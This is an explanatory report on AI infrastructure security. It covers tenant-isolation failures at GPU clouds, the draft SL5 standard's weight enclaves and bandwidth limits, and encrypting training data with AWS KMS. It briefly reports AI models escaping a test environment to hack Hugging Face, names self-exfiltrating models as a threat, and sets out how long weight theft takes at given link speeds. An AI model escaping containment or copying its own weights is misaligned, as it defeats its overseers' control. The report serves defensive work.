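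Together these errors gave the testers three possible ways to steal another tenant's credentials or run code on its machines. The testers built one of these attacks in an afternoon and demonstrated it on a second account the provider had set up for them. A default-deny policy would have blocked some routes between tenants, but an intruder who broke out of a container could still have reached other tenants' programs on the same server without using the network.

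One of the other tenants was a prominent company that ran open models for customers over the internet. Anyone could download those models, so the main risk was to the company's customers. An intruder could have read their prompts and might have altered the replies. Some customers use AI agents that carry out commands in a reply without asking for approval, so an altered reply could have run code on their computers. Nanos and colleagues describe this as a risk but do not report doing it.

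The provider fixed the problems after several reminders over a few months, mainly by upgrading vCluster and following its recommendations. The company behind vCluster accepted the finding. Its *For AI Clouds, Hard Tenant Isolation Is Not Optional. SemiAnalysis Agrees* (2026) explains that the provider had chosen "shared nodes", a mode meant for teams within one company. It gives each tenant its own control plane but does not isolate their programs. A cloud with outside customers should choose "private nodes", which reserves servers for each tenant, and put each tenant on a separate network.

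vCluster also says that it worked with the provider before publication, which makes it a second witness to the case. It is not a disinterested one, as it sells tools for setting up private nodes, and SemiAnalysis's published criteria recommend that mode by name. In June, vCluster (2026) had advertised its place in those criteria under the headline "ClusterMAX Named vCluster as a Security Requirement".

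### One token for every tenant's monitoring data

Another provider gave its customers a dashboard for monitoring their machines. At first, the testers' dashboard also showed another customer's machine. After the provider fixed this, the testers found that the dashboard's access token could still read every customer's logs and measurements. The provider had separated customers only in the dashboard's display, and the underlying database accepted one token for all their data.

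The exposed records covered banks, telecoms companies, AI research institutions and a national intelligence agency. They included how busy each GPU was, project names, disk use by directory and the number of requests to AI models. Nanos and colleagues do not report finding weights or training data, but an intruder could use such records to work out which customer was training a large model and which directories were filling up with checkpoints.

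The dashboard had a legitimate connection to the database, so better network segmentation would not have helped here. The database itself has to enforce the boundary, using a separate token for each tenant so that each token can read only that tenant's records.

### DPUs and containers

NVIDIA's BlueField DPUs ship in host-trusted mode by default, which leaves a private link between the server and the DPU's own processor. The testers looked for this link at only a handful of providers. They found it on at least one server but do not report using it.

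A tenant's changes to the DPU through this link could outlast the tenancy, because the DPU stores its own software and reinstalling the server's operating system doesn't replace it. Nanos and colleagues therefore recommend closing the link and reinstalling the DPU's software between tenants. Under NVIDIA's requirements for AI clouds, operators must wipe drives and memory between tenants and reset the server's BIOS and security chip, but that requirement does not mention the DPU.

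Outdated container software was a more common problem. A flaw called NVIDIAScape let a malicious container run code as root on its host machine, because a privileged NVIDIA program accepted settings from the container. NVIDIA fixed it in version 1.17.8 of its container toolkit. *ClusterMAX™ 2.0* (Nanos, Nishball and Shen, 2025) reported that the flaw worked at over a dozen providers, and the testers still found it at several in 2026.

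In the 2026 tests of this flaw, the container ran inside a virtual machine, so the testers gained control of the virtual machine but not the physical server. They did not try to go further. Had the container been the only barrier, they would have controlled a server that other tenants might also have been using. The article also lists breakouts from virtual machines on shared servers among its results, but gives no details.

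### How common the failures are

The article refers to "most neoclouds" in its title but does not say how many of the 25 providers had each fault. It describes two InfiniBand cases, one dashboard case and one demonstration of code running across tenants. It also says that only a handful of providers automatically track security bulletins, while the rest mostly install updates monthly or less often. This evidence shows that the faults exist at working GPU clouds, but it is not enough to estimate how often they occur.

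The sample is not random either. The providers had supplied clusters for a rating, and some of them prepared for it. In 2025, after SemiAnalysis sent out its criteria, several providers patched serious flaws or installed important software for the first time shortly before handing over their clusters. Such preparation may have made their security look better than what customers usually got. Rushed setup could also make it look worse, as apparently happened on the cluster without an M_Key.

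One of the InfiniBand findings, apparently the one with 532 hostnames, dates from November 2025, which is outside the main test period. The provider's marketing team twice asked SemiAnalysis to remove or soften a sentence about the visible endpoints, saying it could harm the brand and that engineers had fixed the keys by the end of 2025. SemiAnalysis corrected the date of the test and kept the finding. The provider's complaint was about the wording, which is some evidence that the fault was real.

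SemiAnalysis has a commercial interest in alarming findings, because it sells research on the AI industry and such findings bring it attention. Patel, Chen and Nishball (2025), in *The GPU Cloud ClusterMAX™ Rating System*, state that none of the firm's income from clients depends on particular ratings. The audit also leaves most of the vulnerable providers unnamed, so outsiders cannot check those cases and customers cannot tell whether their own provider was affected. It does name Microsoft's Azure, whose NVIDIA driver was older than the recommended minimum, a much smaller failing than those above.

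The confirmed fixes make the individual findings hard to dismiss, although some were confirmed only by the provider. They provide little evidence about clusters that nobody tested. *ClusterMAX 3.0* (Nanos, Harshe and Kruse, 2026) counted 323 providers in the market, about 13 times the number in the audit.

A shortage of expertise may explain some of the errors. Cyprus Mail's *AI growth exposes weaknesses in neocloud infrastructure* (2026) reports that a separate audit of 50 neoclouds by the research firm Omdia found 43 percent of them looking for networking and security specialists. In 2025, Patel and colleagues partly blamed NVIDIA for publishing too little about InfiniBand's keys, and later that year SemiAnalysis asked NVIDIA to audit every GPU cloud that uses InfiniBand. NVIDIA has since acknowledged that operators underuse its security features because they understand InfiniBand less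 well than Ethernet.

Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI, responded to the audit by warning that AI agents that escape human control might take over a neocloud to run more copies of themselves. He called on companies with strong cybersecurity models to help neoclouds defend themselves. By November 30, *Cybersecurity Monday* (Nanos, Cloutier and colleagues, 2026) had described neoclouds and companies that run models for others as targets and listed recent breaches at Lightning AI and Fireworks. It does not link either breach to a fault from the audit.

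### What automated settings would catch

NVIDIA announced its one-click InfiniBand profiles in June 2026, before the audit came out. Two of the profiles are for multi-tenant clouds. "Bare Metal Cloud" sets up partitions for tenants. "Secured Bare Metal Cloud" also sets the M_Key, the SA_Key and several other management keys, and turns on the enhanced trust model for the directory.

Only the "Secured" profile fully covers both InfiniBand cases. "Bare Metal Cloud" should prevent the partition errors if it makes tenants limited members of the default partition, but the announcement does not specify whether it does. That profile would not have set the missing M_Key or protected the directory with a new SA_Key.

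NVIDIA also offers a security report that looks for errors in the network's settings. According to NVIDIA's manual, an administrator starts the report and chooses whether to test the partition keys, so the report could miss a partition error if the administrator leaves that test out. NVIDIA's *InfiniBand Setup* requires a recent version of UFM and matching switch updates for its multi-tenant configuration, so older installations may need an upgrade first.

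The profiles do nothing about the other common errors that the testers list:

| Error | What it can expose | Fix | Do NVIDIA's InfiniBand profiles cover it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Default partition left open, or management keys not set | Names of other tenants' machines; possibly network settings | Limited membership; all keys set | Yes, fully only in the "Secured" profile |
| No tenant boundaries on the front-end network | Other tenants' machines and services | A separate network for each tenant | No |
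| Shared Kubernetes control plane and servers | Metadata; with further errors, data and control of machines | Separate control planes and servers | No |
| Containers as the only barrier | Control of the server | Virtual machines or whole servers; prompt updates | No |
| Storage on a shared network | Other tenants' files, if permissions also fail | Separate networks and correct permissions | No |
| One monitoring token for all tenants | Logs and measurements | A token for each tenant | No |
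| Tenant access to management controllers or DPUs | Control of hardware or network rules | Blocked access; DPUs in zero-trust mode | No |
| Servers passed on without a fresh installation | Leftover data or altered software | Wipe and reinstall, including the DPU | No |

Hedgehog, which sells software that configures networks to isolate GPU tenants, argues in *SemiAnalysis Just Field-Tested Our Whitepaper. It Passed. Most Neoclouds Didn't* that the network should provide this isolation because virtual machines and containers cannot do so reliably. By its own model, an average incident affects about 72 percent of a cluster with no internal boundaries and about 4 percent of one whose switches enforce boundaries. The audit only partly supports Hedgehog's argument. The testers broke out of both containers and virtual machines, but in the InfiniBand failures, the network itself failed to isolate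 tenants. Automatic configuration would help with those failures, but a network boundary could not have fixed the monitoring token.

A developer that rents a cluster can check some of this itself. SemiAnalysis offers a free tool that compares a cluster's software with the minimum safe versions, but the developer cannot use it to inspect the provider's monitoring database or find out which employees can read its logs. In 2025, Patel and colleagues advised customers to write the required InfiniBand keys into their contracts. Their list of six keys left out the SA_Key, one of the two that the provider with the 532 visible hostnames had set incorrectly.

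Frontier AI companies have more bargaining power. According to Nanos and colleagues, they rent whole bare-metal clusters, insist on zero-trust policies and generally give the cloud's staff only read access to their systems. Renting the whole cluster removes most of the risk from neighbouring tenants, but the developer then has to set up the boundaries between its own teams and its weights.

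## The draft Security Level 5 standard: enclaves and bandwidth limits for weights

Even a developer that has a cluster to itself must keep most of its staff and software away from the weights. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026) proposes a way to protect the weights from the strongest attackers on RAND's scale, state cyber forces pursuing a top-priority target. Version 0.1, from March 2026, would keep the weights in small isolated networks and limit how fast data can leave them. If the limit is low enough, an intruder who controlled every computer in such a network would still need months to copy the weights out.

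The draft comes from the SL5 Task Force, a nonprofit effort that began in March 2025. Its leaders are Lisa Thiergart and Philip Reiner, who is also chief executive of the Institute for Security and Technology. *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, published by the institute, lists AI companies, chip providers and data centre operators among the participants. The draft's acknowledgements include senior security staff at Anthropic and OpenAI, with the caveat that contributors do not necessarily endorse all of it.

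The task force wants AI companies to have the option of SL5 by 2028 or 2029, and to be able to switch to it within six months of deciding to. This first version therefore covers only measures that take years to arrange, such as buildings, chips and staff vetting. It is written as additions to SP 800-53, NIST's catalogue of security controls.

Thiergart and colleagues assume an attack comparable to the work of 1,000 experts whose skills are years ahead of public knowledge, which can last for years and cost up to $1 billion. They mainly have in mind a company whose models can almost do AI research without people. They expect such a model to earn more through internal research than through sales to customers, and their network offers no publicly accessible services. They also count models that try to copy themselves out as a threat, but this version of the standard has no measures specific to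 that threat.

### What runs inside a Weight Enclave

The SL5 network is air-gapped, meaning it has no connection to the internet or any other outside network. It can span several buildings, including offices far from the data centre, over encrypted links. Every room with access to the network must meet rules based on US standards for handling secret intelligence. These rules ban wireless devices and, where safety codes allow, windows. Data from outside first goes to a separate staging area, where software screens it for malicious content and people review what the software flags.

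This network contains the Weight Enclaves, isolated subnetworks for the machines that need direct access to the weights. Training, fine-tuning, inference (running the model to answer requests) and mechanistic interpretability (studying the model's internal workings) all happen there. An enclave runs only code that has passed testing and carries a valid signature, and nobody may write and run code interactively inside it.

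Most other research stays outside the enclaves. For example, when a researcher asks the model to design an experiment, the request enters the enclave through a narrow interface, the model runs there, and its answer comes back as text. Any code in the answer runs in the wider SL5 network, on a confined machine with few privileges and no copy of the weights. Nobody has fully reviewed such code, so running it beside the weights could give an attacker, or the model itself, a way to copy them. Less dangerous models can also run outside the enclaves.

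Each enclave must fit within one facility, and no network may directly connect two enclaves. The main reason is the limit on outgoing data. Two sites that train one model together have to exchange gradients, the proposed adjustments to the weights, and a full set contains one number for every weight. A link fast enough for that exchange would also be fast enough for an attacker to copy the model out. Staff must therefore use encrypted drives to move large amounts of data between enclaves.

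### The arithmetic of the outbound limit

A model with one trillion parameters, stored at two bytes each, takes up 2 terabytes, or 16 trillion bits. Dividing that size by the link's speed gives the shortest time in which a thief could copy the model. The last column assumes that the thief first compresses the weights from 16 bits each to four, which usually reduces the model's quality somewhat.

| Outbound limit | Full copy (2 TB) | Compressed copy (0.5 TB) |
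|---|---|---|
| 400 Gb/s | 40 seconds | 10 seconds |
| 1 Gb/s | 4.4 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 10 Mb/s | 18.5 days | 4.6 days |
| 1 Mb/s | 185 days | 46 days |

The first row gives the speed of a single fast network card in a GPU cluster. An attacker using that speed would finish copying the weights before anyone could respond to an alarm, while a 1 Mb/s limit would give the security team months to notice.

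The draft requires hardware to enforce the limit, so an intruder who takes over the servers cannot raise it. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, an earlier online essay, describes how a developer might build such a limit with outgoing cables that are physically incapable of high speeds. Optical splitters would also copy the outgoing signal to several independent counters, some made by different manufacturing processes, so that a back door in one would not hide a theft from the others.

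Thiergart and colleagues leave each organisation to choose a bandwidth limit that suits the size of its model and the attackers it expects. The attacker they assume can spend years on an operation, so even 185 days is not too long unless someone notices the theft. A limit of about 170 kilobits per second, roughly three times the speed of a dial-up modem, would stretch a full copy to three years, by which time the stolen model might have lost much of its value.

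A developer also has to set the bandwidth limit for all copies of a model combined. If ten enclaves hold the same model and each may send 1 Mb/s, an intruder in all ten could take a different tenth of the weights from each and have the full set in 18.5 days.

### When the output is as large as the weights

The bandwidth limit works only if the weights are much larger than the data that must legitimately leave the enclave. Thiergart and colleagues state this assumption and call for other controls where it does not hold.

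It is plausible for a research network that mostly exchanges text. At two bytes per token, a 1 Mb/s link carries 62,500 tokens a second. A large public service needs much more bandwidth. *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* cites a claim by Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, that the company generated about 100 billion words a day. That is roughly 133 billion tokens, or 270 gigabytes a day, so a link that could carry this output could also carry the weights of the 2-terabyte model in about a week.

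The essay suggests compressing the output with a second, weaker model whose theft would matter less. Copies of the weaker model run both inside and outside the protected site. Each copy predicts the next token of the strong model's answer, and the protected site sends only the information needed to correct the prediction. Predictable tokens therefore use almost no bandwidth.

In the essay's example, a future model with 100 terabytes of weights writes a short book for every person on Earth, about 800 trillion tokens. Compressed to 0.1 bits per token, the books take up 10 terabytes, a tenth of the size of the weights. But when Fabien Roger tested the method on small open models, the compressed output took just under one bit per token, and at one bit the books would be as large as the weights. His test also turned off the randomness models normally use when writing, which makes text easier to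 predict.

The draft suggests simpler ways to save bandwidth, such as keeping the model's intermediate reasoning inside the enclave and sending out only the final answer. The developer then has to store and check that reasoning inside the enclave, or lose a way of noticing misbehaviour.

A thief would find it hard to use the whole allowance. Most of the outgoing traffic is answers that people read, and hiding many stolen bits in them would make them noticeably worse. The developer can also regularly reorder the model's neurons without changing its results, so that pieces of the weights copied before and after a reordering don't fit together without extra work.

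The essay gives a chance of about 25 percent that upload limits could cheaply force thieves to resort to physical break-ins, and about 60 percent that compressing output and restricting uploads would be a useful line of defence. These are guesses by one person who is not a security specialist, and they depend mainly on how much output a company's best model produces, which outsiders do not know.

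Even a strict bandwidth limit doesn't stop an intruder from using the model where it is, without copying it. The limit also does as little to protect other small secrets as it does to protect keys. In *Security*, a talk on protecting data centres and weights, Thiergart (2025) pointed out that the techniques behind a model may amount to a couple of lines of code.

### Two encryptors on each line

Links between buildings in the SL5 network can run through places the developer does not control. The draft requires at least two encryptors in a row on each link, from different manufacturers. The second device encrypts the output of the first, and another pair at the far end removes both layers. If one manufacturer's product has a flaw or a back door, the other layer still hides the traffic. The US National Security Agency (NSA) has a similar "Rule of Two" for protecting classified information with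 commercial products.

Each encryptor must contain a cryptographic module certified to at least FIPS 140-3 Level 3. Thiergart and colleagues are unsure whether this is enough to protect against a state attacker. The NSA certifies stronger Type 1 equipment, but only the US government and its contractors can get it. The draft defines different suppliers as different manufacturers, so products from two suppliers could still share a chip or software library, and therefore a flaw.

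Two devices in a row also make outages more likely, because the link goes down if either one fails. The draft leaves open how to provide spares without creating an unencrypted path. Encryptors also do not hinder an intruder who controls a computer at either end of the link, where the traffic is readable.

### A key store in every accelerator

The draft extends the idea of a hardware security module to the accelerators inside the enclaves (the GPUs and similar chips that run the model). Each accelerator must have a separate secure component for its keys, which the host server cannot read. The manufacturer also builds in a permanent identity key, which lets the chip prove which device it is and what firmware it runs (attestation).

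The weights arrive at the server encrypted. The accelerator blocks the server from the relevant part of the accelerator's memory, then decrypts the weights and computes with them. It encrypts any data that will leave the accelerator before it lets the server read that memory again. Accelerators also encrypt the data they send each other over links such as NVLink. An intruder with full control of the server should therefore see only encrypted data.

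Because the chips compute on decrypted weights, the draft requires tamper protection for the processor cores and memory as well as the key store. It also requires the chips to check the signature on all code they run.

Signed code can still leak data if an intruder runs approved operations in an unapproved order. For example, one operation might legitimately copy a block of memory and another might legitimately export a result, but together they could export the weights. The draft suggests having the chip's firmware enforce an approved sequence, or combining operations into larger programs and checking each program as a whole. It is an open question whether either method suits ordinary training and interpretability work.

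Current chips do not meet all these requirements. According to Thiergart and colleagues, memory isolation on NVIDIA's Blackwell GPUs depends partly on the server's main processor, and vendors do not claim that their commercial designs withstand physical attacks. New security features take years to design into a chip, so suitable accelerators may not arrive by 2028 or 2029.

*AI Security Priorities*, a July 2026 research agenda, proposes going further with a "secure weight module". This device, close to an HSM for weights, would store the weights and do all the computing inside one tamper-resistant enclosure with a minimal interface to the outside.

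### Training across several sites

The ban on networks between enclaves could be the most expensive rule in the draft. Companies may want to spread a training run over several sites because no single site has enough power or chips. With ordinary training methods, the sites would need to exchange gradients far more often than staff could carry drives between them.

The draft offers one speculative way around this for reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and is rewarded for its successes. Each site could train separately and exchange gradients once a day on encrypted drives. Delivering 2 terabytes of gradients a day is equivalent to a constant link of about 185 Mb/s, far more than a tight outbound limit would allow. But each site would train for a day without the others' updates, and nobody knows yet whether training would go well under those conditions.

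Thiergart and colleagues describe this as an open question and ask for evidence that could change the rule. They might allow a long-distance line if several encryptors in a row could secure it against a state. But encryption protects only against eavesdropping and tampering on the line. An intruder inside one enclave could still use a fast line to move the weights quickly to another site, where the controls might be weaker.

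The draft Security Level 5 standard also leaves open whether private companies can vet staff well enough without government help, and whether software can reliably detect malicious training data. It lets a company's own security chief certify the company's buildings, though how much assurance this gives is an open question. The draft does not settle whether an enclave needs its own rack, room or building.

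### The cost to researchers

Enclaves would inconvenience researchers who study a model's internals the most, because they need direct access to the weights. They usually work by running a few lines of code, looking at the result and trying something else. Inside an enclave, each change to the code would have to pass testing and be signed before it could run.

In the rooms, anyone without the highest of five staff clearances needs a constant escort, and two authorised people must be present at all times. Thiergart warned in 2025 that the extreme separation of information common in US government programmes would reduce AI companies' productivity too much, and that engineers do not want to move to remote data centres. The draft partly addresses the reluctance to move by allowing offices in cities such as San Francisco to join the network if the company builds them to the same standard.

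In *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5*, Nevo argues for preparing to use Security Level 5 without applying it to every model. He proposes small government-backed pilot sites that could run a finished model but not train one from scratch. These sites could test the technology and house a model found after training to need more protection. Full-scale facilities would cost tens of billions of dollars. A pilot site would avoid the problem of distributed training, but it could not protect the weights during the original training run.

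### What AI companies say they do

The most relevant published measures are Anthropic's. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL3 Protections* announced "preliminary" limits on the bandwidth out of the systems that hold its weights. ASL-3 is a level in the company's own safety policy. The company didn't say how low the limits were, and it expected them to make it hard for a thief to finish copying the weights before being detected only "over time". Setting the limits had already helped by forcing the company to work out where its data was going.

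The same announcement described two-person control over access to the weights. An employee who needs access logs in with a physical security key and gives a reason, and a second person has to approve the request. The permission expires automatically. A thief with one employee's account would still need someone else's approval, although an approver who agrees out of habit would add little protection.

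Anthropic designed these measures to stop weaker attackers than the SL5 draft addresses. In its full report, the company placed state attackers and sophisticated insiders outside the scope of ASL-3. It also said that it might eventually have to move its weights to air-gapped networks, and described the bandwidth limits as a step towards that.

In the version of its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) that took effect on July 8, Anthropic promises to maintain or improve its ASL-3 protections and to pursue "moonshot" research into security against the best-resourced attackers. For models that could automate AI research, the policy recommends that the whole industry reach roughly SL4, one level below the draft standard, but Anthropic does not commit to doing so alone. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap* (2026) reports that the company had chosen and begun two moonshot projects by April 2.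 The public version omits some details of Anthropic's current protections to avoid helping attackers.

OpenAI and Google DeepMind had promised less in the 2025 policies that Nevo reviewed. DeepMind planned SL2, which should stop opportunistic professional hackers, even for models that could substantially help someone cause mass casualties. OpenAI, by his account, committed to no concrete security measures for models that made biological or chemical terrorism significantly more likely. Nevo led the RAND report that defined these levels, so he is judging the companies by his own scale. Both companies may have strengthened their policies since, and their actual security may differ from their written commitments. Thiergart's informal impression in 2025 was that most leading AI companies were finishing SL2 or approaching SL3, and that a few were perhaps working on parts of SL4.

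### The debate over full disconnection

In July 2026, OpenAI models escaped an isolated test environment and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The incident is evidence that shared services allowed across an isolation boundary can defeat it. Several security specialists responded by calling for true air gaps. *Frontier AI Testing Needs Stronger Isolation After OpenAI Hugging Face Hack* (Alspach, 2026) quotes Harpreet Sidhu, who leads cybersecurity at the consulting firm Accenture, as saying that air-gapping "kind of isn't optional anymore" because a capable agent will keep looking for a weakness that leads to the next system.

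Others argue that a sealed test can underestimate what a model would do in the real world. Claims Journal's *AI Firms Debate Putting Cyber Tests Online After Model Hacks* (2026) reports that Dan Lahav, who runs the testing company Irregular, thinks some models may need controlled access to realistic online environments, including the internet. Lahav has a stake in the debate, since his company sells such tests, and its configuration errors let models reach the internet during some of them. But a developer that never sees what a model can do against real defences may misjudge how much protection the model's weights need.

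The two positions conflict more over testing than over storing weights. Lahav's argument is about what a model can reach during a test, and it gives no reason to put the weights on a machine with a fast internet connection. A developer could keep the weights in an enclave and pass only the model's commands to a test system outside. This would protect the weights but not the test's potential victims, because even a 1 Mb/s link can easily carry the commands needed for a cyberattack. The SL5 draft prevents such attacks by cutting off the whole surrounding network, so a company that adopted it would need a separate arrangement for realistic online tests.

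OpenAI's response relies partly on faster detection. According to Claims Journal, the company plans to monitor its most capable unreleased models more closely and aims to alert its safety teams to worrying behaviour within 30 minutes. Whether such an alert comes in time to protect the weights depends on the speed of the link. A 10 Gb/s connection can carry all 2 terabytes in 27 minutes, while a 10 Mb/s connection would carry about a thousandth of that in 30 minutes.

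An air gap still leaves some routes into the SL5 network, because training data, software updates and drives have to enter it. Thiergart and colleagues concede that current screening cannot reliably catch malicious data from a sophisticated attacker. The enclaves also have to accept new code and answer requests from the rest of the network. The services that handle these need the same scrutiny as an internet connection, since an attacker who has got into the wider network will try them first.

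## Encrypting a training set with keys in a cloud HSM

Before it reaches a GPU, training data often sits for months in cloud storage that many people and programs can read. Encrypting the data helps only if the key is safe, so the large cloud companies rent out keys held in HSMs, usually through a key management service (KMS). The main example here is AWS KMS, from Amazon Web Services (AWS), which publishes much of its design.

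### How AWS KMS holds a key

AWS runs KMS on two layers of machines. Customers' programs connect to web-facing servers, called hosts, which check the caller's identity and permissions. A fleet of HSMs behind the hosts does the cryptography. The customer's main key is a wrapping key, which is usually used to encrypt other keys.

According to AWS, the wrapping key exists in plaintext only inside the HSMs and only while in use. Otherwise, KMS keeps an encrypted copy in ordinary durable storage. The HSMs in one Region (a group of AWS data centres in one area) share the keys that decrypt these copies, so a customer's key survives if one HSM fails. If a customer asks for a multi-Region key, KMS also copies it to HSMs in another Region.

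AWS staff administer the HSMs. Each operator uses a hardware token to authenticate their actions, and AWS sets how many operators must approve each command. KMS has no mechanism for exporting a wrapping key in plaintext. Customers mostly have to rely on AWS's own account of these arrangements, because the HSMs' FIPS 140-3 Level 3 certificate covers only the devices.

### Encrypting and reading one shard

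KMS encrypts at most 4 kilobytes per request with a wrapping key. Sending it a training set of 100 terabytes would take about 24 billion requests, or 28 days at 10,000 requests a second. Envelope encryption avoids this by sending only small keys to KMS and encrypting the data elsewhere. Developers usually divide a training set into files called shards, and each shard gets its own data key:

1. An administrator creates one wrapping key in KMS for the whole dataset.
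2. The program that prepares the data asks KMS for a data key. KMS returns a new 256-bit key in two forms, one in plaintext and one encrypted with the wrapping key.
3. The program encrypts the shard on its own server with the plaintext key. It typically uses AES-GCM, a method that also exposes any later change to the file.
4. The program erases the plaintext key from its memory.
5. It stores the encrypted key next to the encrypted shard.
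6. At training time, the data loader reads both and sends the encrypted key to KMS in a Decrypt request. If the loader has permission, an HSM decrypts the key and KMS returns it in plaintext.
7. The loader decrypts the shard, passes the data to the training program and erases the key.

Someone who copies the storage gets the encrypted shards and the encrypted data keys, but can decrypt neither without KMS. The wrapping key stays in the HSM, but the plaintext data key passes through a KMS host on its way to the customer because the customer's encrypted connection ends there.

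This arrangement also makes the wrapping key easy to replace. In a single request, KMS can decrypt a data key with the old wrapping key and encrypt it with a new one, without returning the plaintext. The developer sends one short request per shard and does not have to re-encrypt the 100 terabytes of data. Replacing the wrapping key does not help if a thief already has the plaintext data keys, which will still decrypt the old shards.

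Many developers leave encryption and decryption to the storage service. Amazon S3, for example, can request the data keys, encrypt files as they arrive and decrypt them for any program with permission. The data keys then never reach the training servers, but S3 handles the data in plaintext. If the developer's own program encrypts the files before uploading them, S3 never handles the plaintext.

### How many calls a training set needs

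The number of calls to KMS depends on file size, because each file has its own data key and each key takes one call to unwrap. A 100-terabyte training set needs 100,000 data keys if the developer stores it in 1-gigabyte shards, or 100 million if the developer stores it as 1-megabyte objects. KMS limits calls per second, and the table applies the default limits in AWS's *Request quotas* to both cases.

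| Calls per second | Where the limit applies | 100,000 keys | 100 million keys |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,800 | Keys in a customer's own CloudHSM cluster or outside AWS | 56 seconds | 15.4 hours |
| 10,000 | Most Regions | 10 seconds | 2.8 hours |
| 20,000 | Six Regions, including Ohio, London and Tokyo | 5 seconds | 1.4 hours |
| 100,000 | Northern Virginia, Oregon and Ireland | 1 second | 17 minutes |

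AWS (2024) doubled the highest limit from 50,000 to 100,000 in July 2024. Customers can request a higher limit, except for keys in a CloudHSM cluster. A worked example further down the quotas page still uses older, lower figures.

These limits rarely slow training. A run that reads 100 terabytes of text evenly over 60 days needs about 19 megabytes a second, or 19 calls a second with 1-megabyte objects. The limits matter more when a program must read the whole set quickly, for example to filter it or copy it to drives in the cluster. At 10,000 calls a second, such a program can read at most 10 gigabytes a second from 1-megabyte objects, or 10 megabytes a second for each server if 1,000 servers share the work.

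The limit covers all the requests an AWS account makes with the same type of key in a Region, including those S3 makes on its behalf. A batch job that makes too many requests can therefore delay an unrelated training run in the same account. If a program uses a key that belongs to another account, the requests count against the program's account. A developer can therefore give each large job its own quota by running it in a separate account, while keeping the keys in an account run by the security team.

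### Reusing data keys

AWS suggests data key caching to customers who request too many data keys. With caching, the program keeps a plaintext data key in memory and reuses it for several objects. Using each key for 1,000 objects of 1 megabyte cuts the 100 million calls to 100,000, provided the data loader also caches the keys it unwraps.

The result is much like having 1-gigabyte shards, including the drawbacks. Someone who steals one key from memory can read 1,000 objects instead of one. The key also stays in memory longer, so there is more time to steal it. A program that holds a cached key can keep using it after an administrator withdraws the program's permission. The KMS log shows one request instead of 1,000.

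Reusing a key heavily can also weaken the encryption. AWS gives a limit of 2<sup>32</sup> encryptions, about 4.3 billion, for one AES-GCM key with random starting values, and sets itself stricter margins. Encrypting all 100 million objects with a single key would use only about 2 percent of that limit, so for a training set of this size, the harm from a leaked key is a better reason to limit caching.

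AWS's encryption software can also reduce KMS calls while giving every file its own data key. It wraps each data key locally, using a different wrapping key derived from a "branch key" and a random 16-byte value. The program needs KMS only to unlock the branch key. However, stealing the branch key from memory exposes every file under it, rather than the one file exposed by a stolen data key.

### Key policies, encryption context and logs

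A policy attached to each wrapping key lists who may manage or use the key and which operations each may perform. For a training set, a developer could define three roles. The program that prepares the data may request new data keys but not decrypt existing ones. The data loader may decrypt data keys but not create them. A key administrator may change the policy or disable the wrapping key, but may not create or decrypt data keys.

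An administrator who can rewrite the policy can get around the last separation by adding decryption permission to their own role. The developer can require a second person to approve policy changes, or at least set an alarm on them. The developer also needs a "customer managed" key to set its own policy, because some AWS services encrypt data by default with keys that AWS owns and does not let customers view or manage.

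Encryption context allows finer access rules. It is a set of labels, such as "dataset: medical", that a program sends when it requests a data key. KMS binds the labels to the encrypted key and decrypts it only if the later request contains exactly the same labels. Because the labels are not secret, they restrict access only if permissions limit which labels a caller can use. A grant, a form of permission that AWS offers alongside policies, can require particular labels. A job with a grant for "dataset: web" could then not unwrap the medical dataset's key, even though both datasets use the same wrapping key.

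KMS records the use and management of keys in CloudTrail, the AWS logging service. After a break-in, the developer can look up which identity decrypted keys, when and with what labels. Spotting the theft as it happens is harder, because a thief who uses the data loader's identity makes the same calls as the loader, and the log doesn't record what the caller did with the data afterwards. An unusual call rate is one clue, and somebody should investigate when a job that normally makes 19 calls a second suddenly makes 10,000.

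### Who runs the device and who can recover the keys

Cloud HSM services differ mainly in how much control they leave with the cloud company:

| Service | Who administers the HSMs | Who can recover the keys after a failure |
|---|---|---|
| AWS KMS | AWS | AWS, by restoring its encrypted copies inside its HSMs |
| Google Cloud HSM | Google | Google, in a similar way |
| AWS CloudHSM | The customer, on hardware in AWS data centres | Only the customer can authorise it |
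| Azure Managed HSM | Microsoft runs the hardware; the customer controls its own partition | The customer, with a quorum of its own key holders |

With AWS KMS and Google Cloud HSM, customers decide who may use their keys but cannot log in to the devices as administrators. This arrangement suits a developer that mainly fears intruders and its own mistakes. It gives less protection to a developer worried about the cloud company itself, or about a government that can compel that company to act.

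AWS CloudHSM gives the customer a dedicated device that, according to the consultancy Encryption Consulting, "only you can access". The customer creates the device's users and manages their passwords. If the customer loses all the passwords, AWS cannot restore access. A customer can also connect a CloudHSM cluster to KMS and keep the convenient interface, but the 1,800-call limit then applies. For still more independence, KMS can use keys in an HSM outside AWS.

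Azure Managed HSM is a compromise in which Microsoft owns the HSM hardware but gives each customer a cluster of isolated partitions. Each cluster has a "security domain", an encrypted file that the customer needs to rebuild the cluster after a disaster. According to Microsoft's *Security domain in Managed HSM overview*, the customer creates at least three RSA key pairs before using the HSM and sends Microsoft the public keys. The HSM then encrypts the file using Shamir's secret sharing, which splits a secret so that a chosen number of holders can reconstruct it together, while any smaller number learns nothing about it.

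Microsoft recommends requiring at least three holders, although its example requires two out of four. It tells customers to keep the private keys offline, on separate devices in different places. According to Microsoft, a thief would need a backup of the HSM, the security domain and enough of those private keys to recover anything. But the customer could lose the keys in the HSM permanently, since Microsoft cannot recover the security domain. Keys can also be permanently lost with the other services if a customer deletes them or an intruder does so to demand a ransom.

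### What a permitted caller gets

All of these services return plaintext to anyone with permission to decrypt. An intruder who takes over a training server usually gains the data loader's identity and can then decrypt every shard the loader can read. The intruder may not even need KMS, because the data in the server's memory is already decrypted, as weights in use are.

Encryption with a cloud key still protects against other thefts. Someone who breaks into the storage system, steals a drive or exploits a misconfigured file permission gets unreadable files. Reading the data requires permission both to access the storage and to use the key. An administrator can also revoke a stolen identity's KMS access, which stops it from unwrapping any more shards.

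The bandwidth limits in the draft Security Level 5 standard are much less effective against theft of data keys than against theft of the data itself. Copying 100 terabytes over a link of 1 gigabit per second takes about nine days. But the data keys for 100,000 shards total only 3.2 megabytes, which even a link of 1 megabit per second can carry in about 26 seconds. An intruder who has already copied the encrypted shards from storage needs to take only these keys from the cluster to decrypt them.

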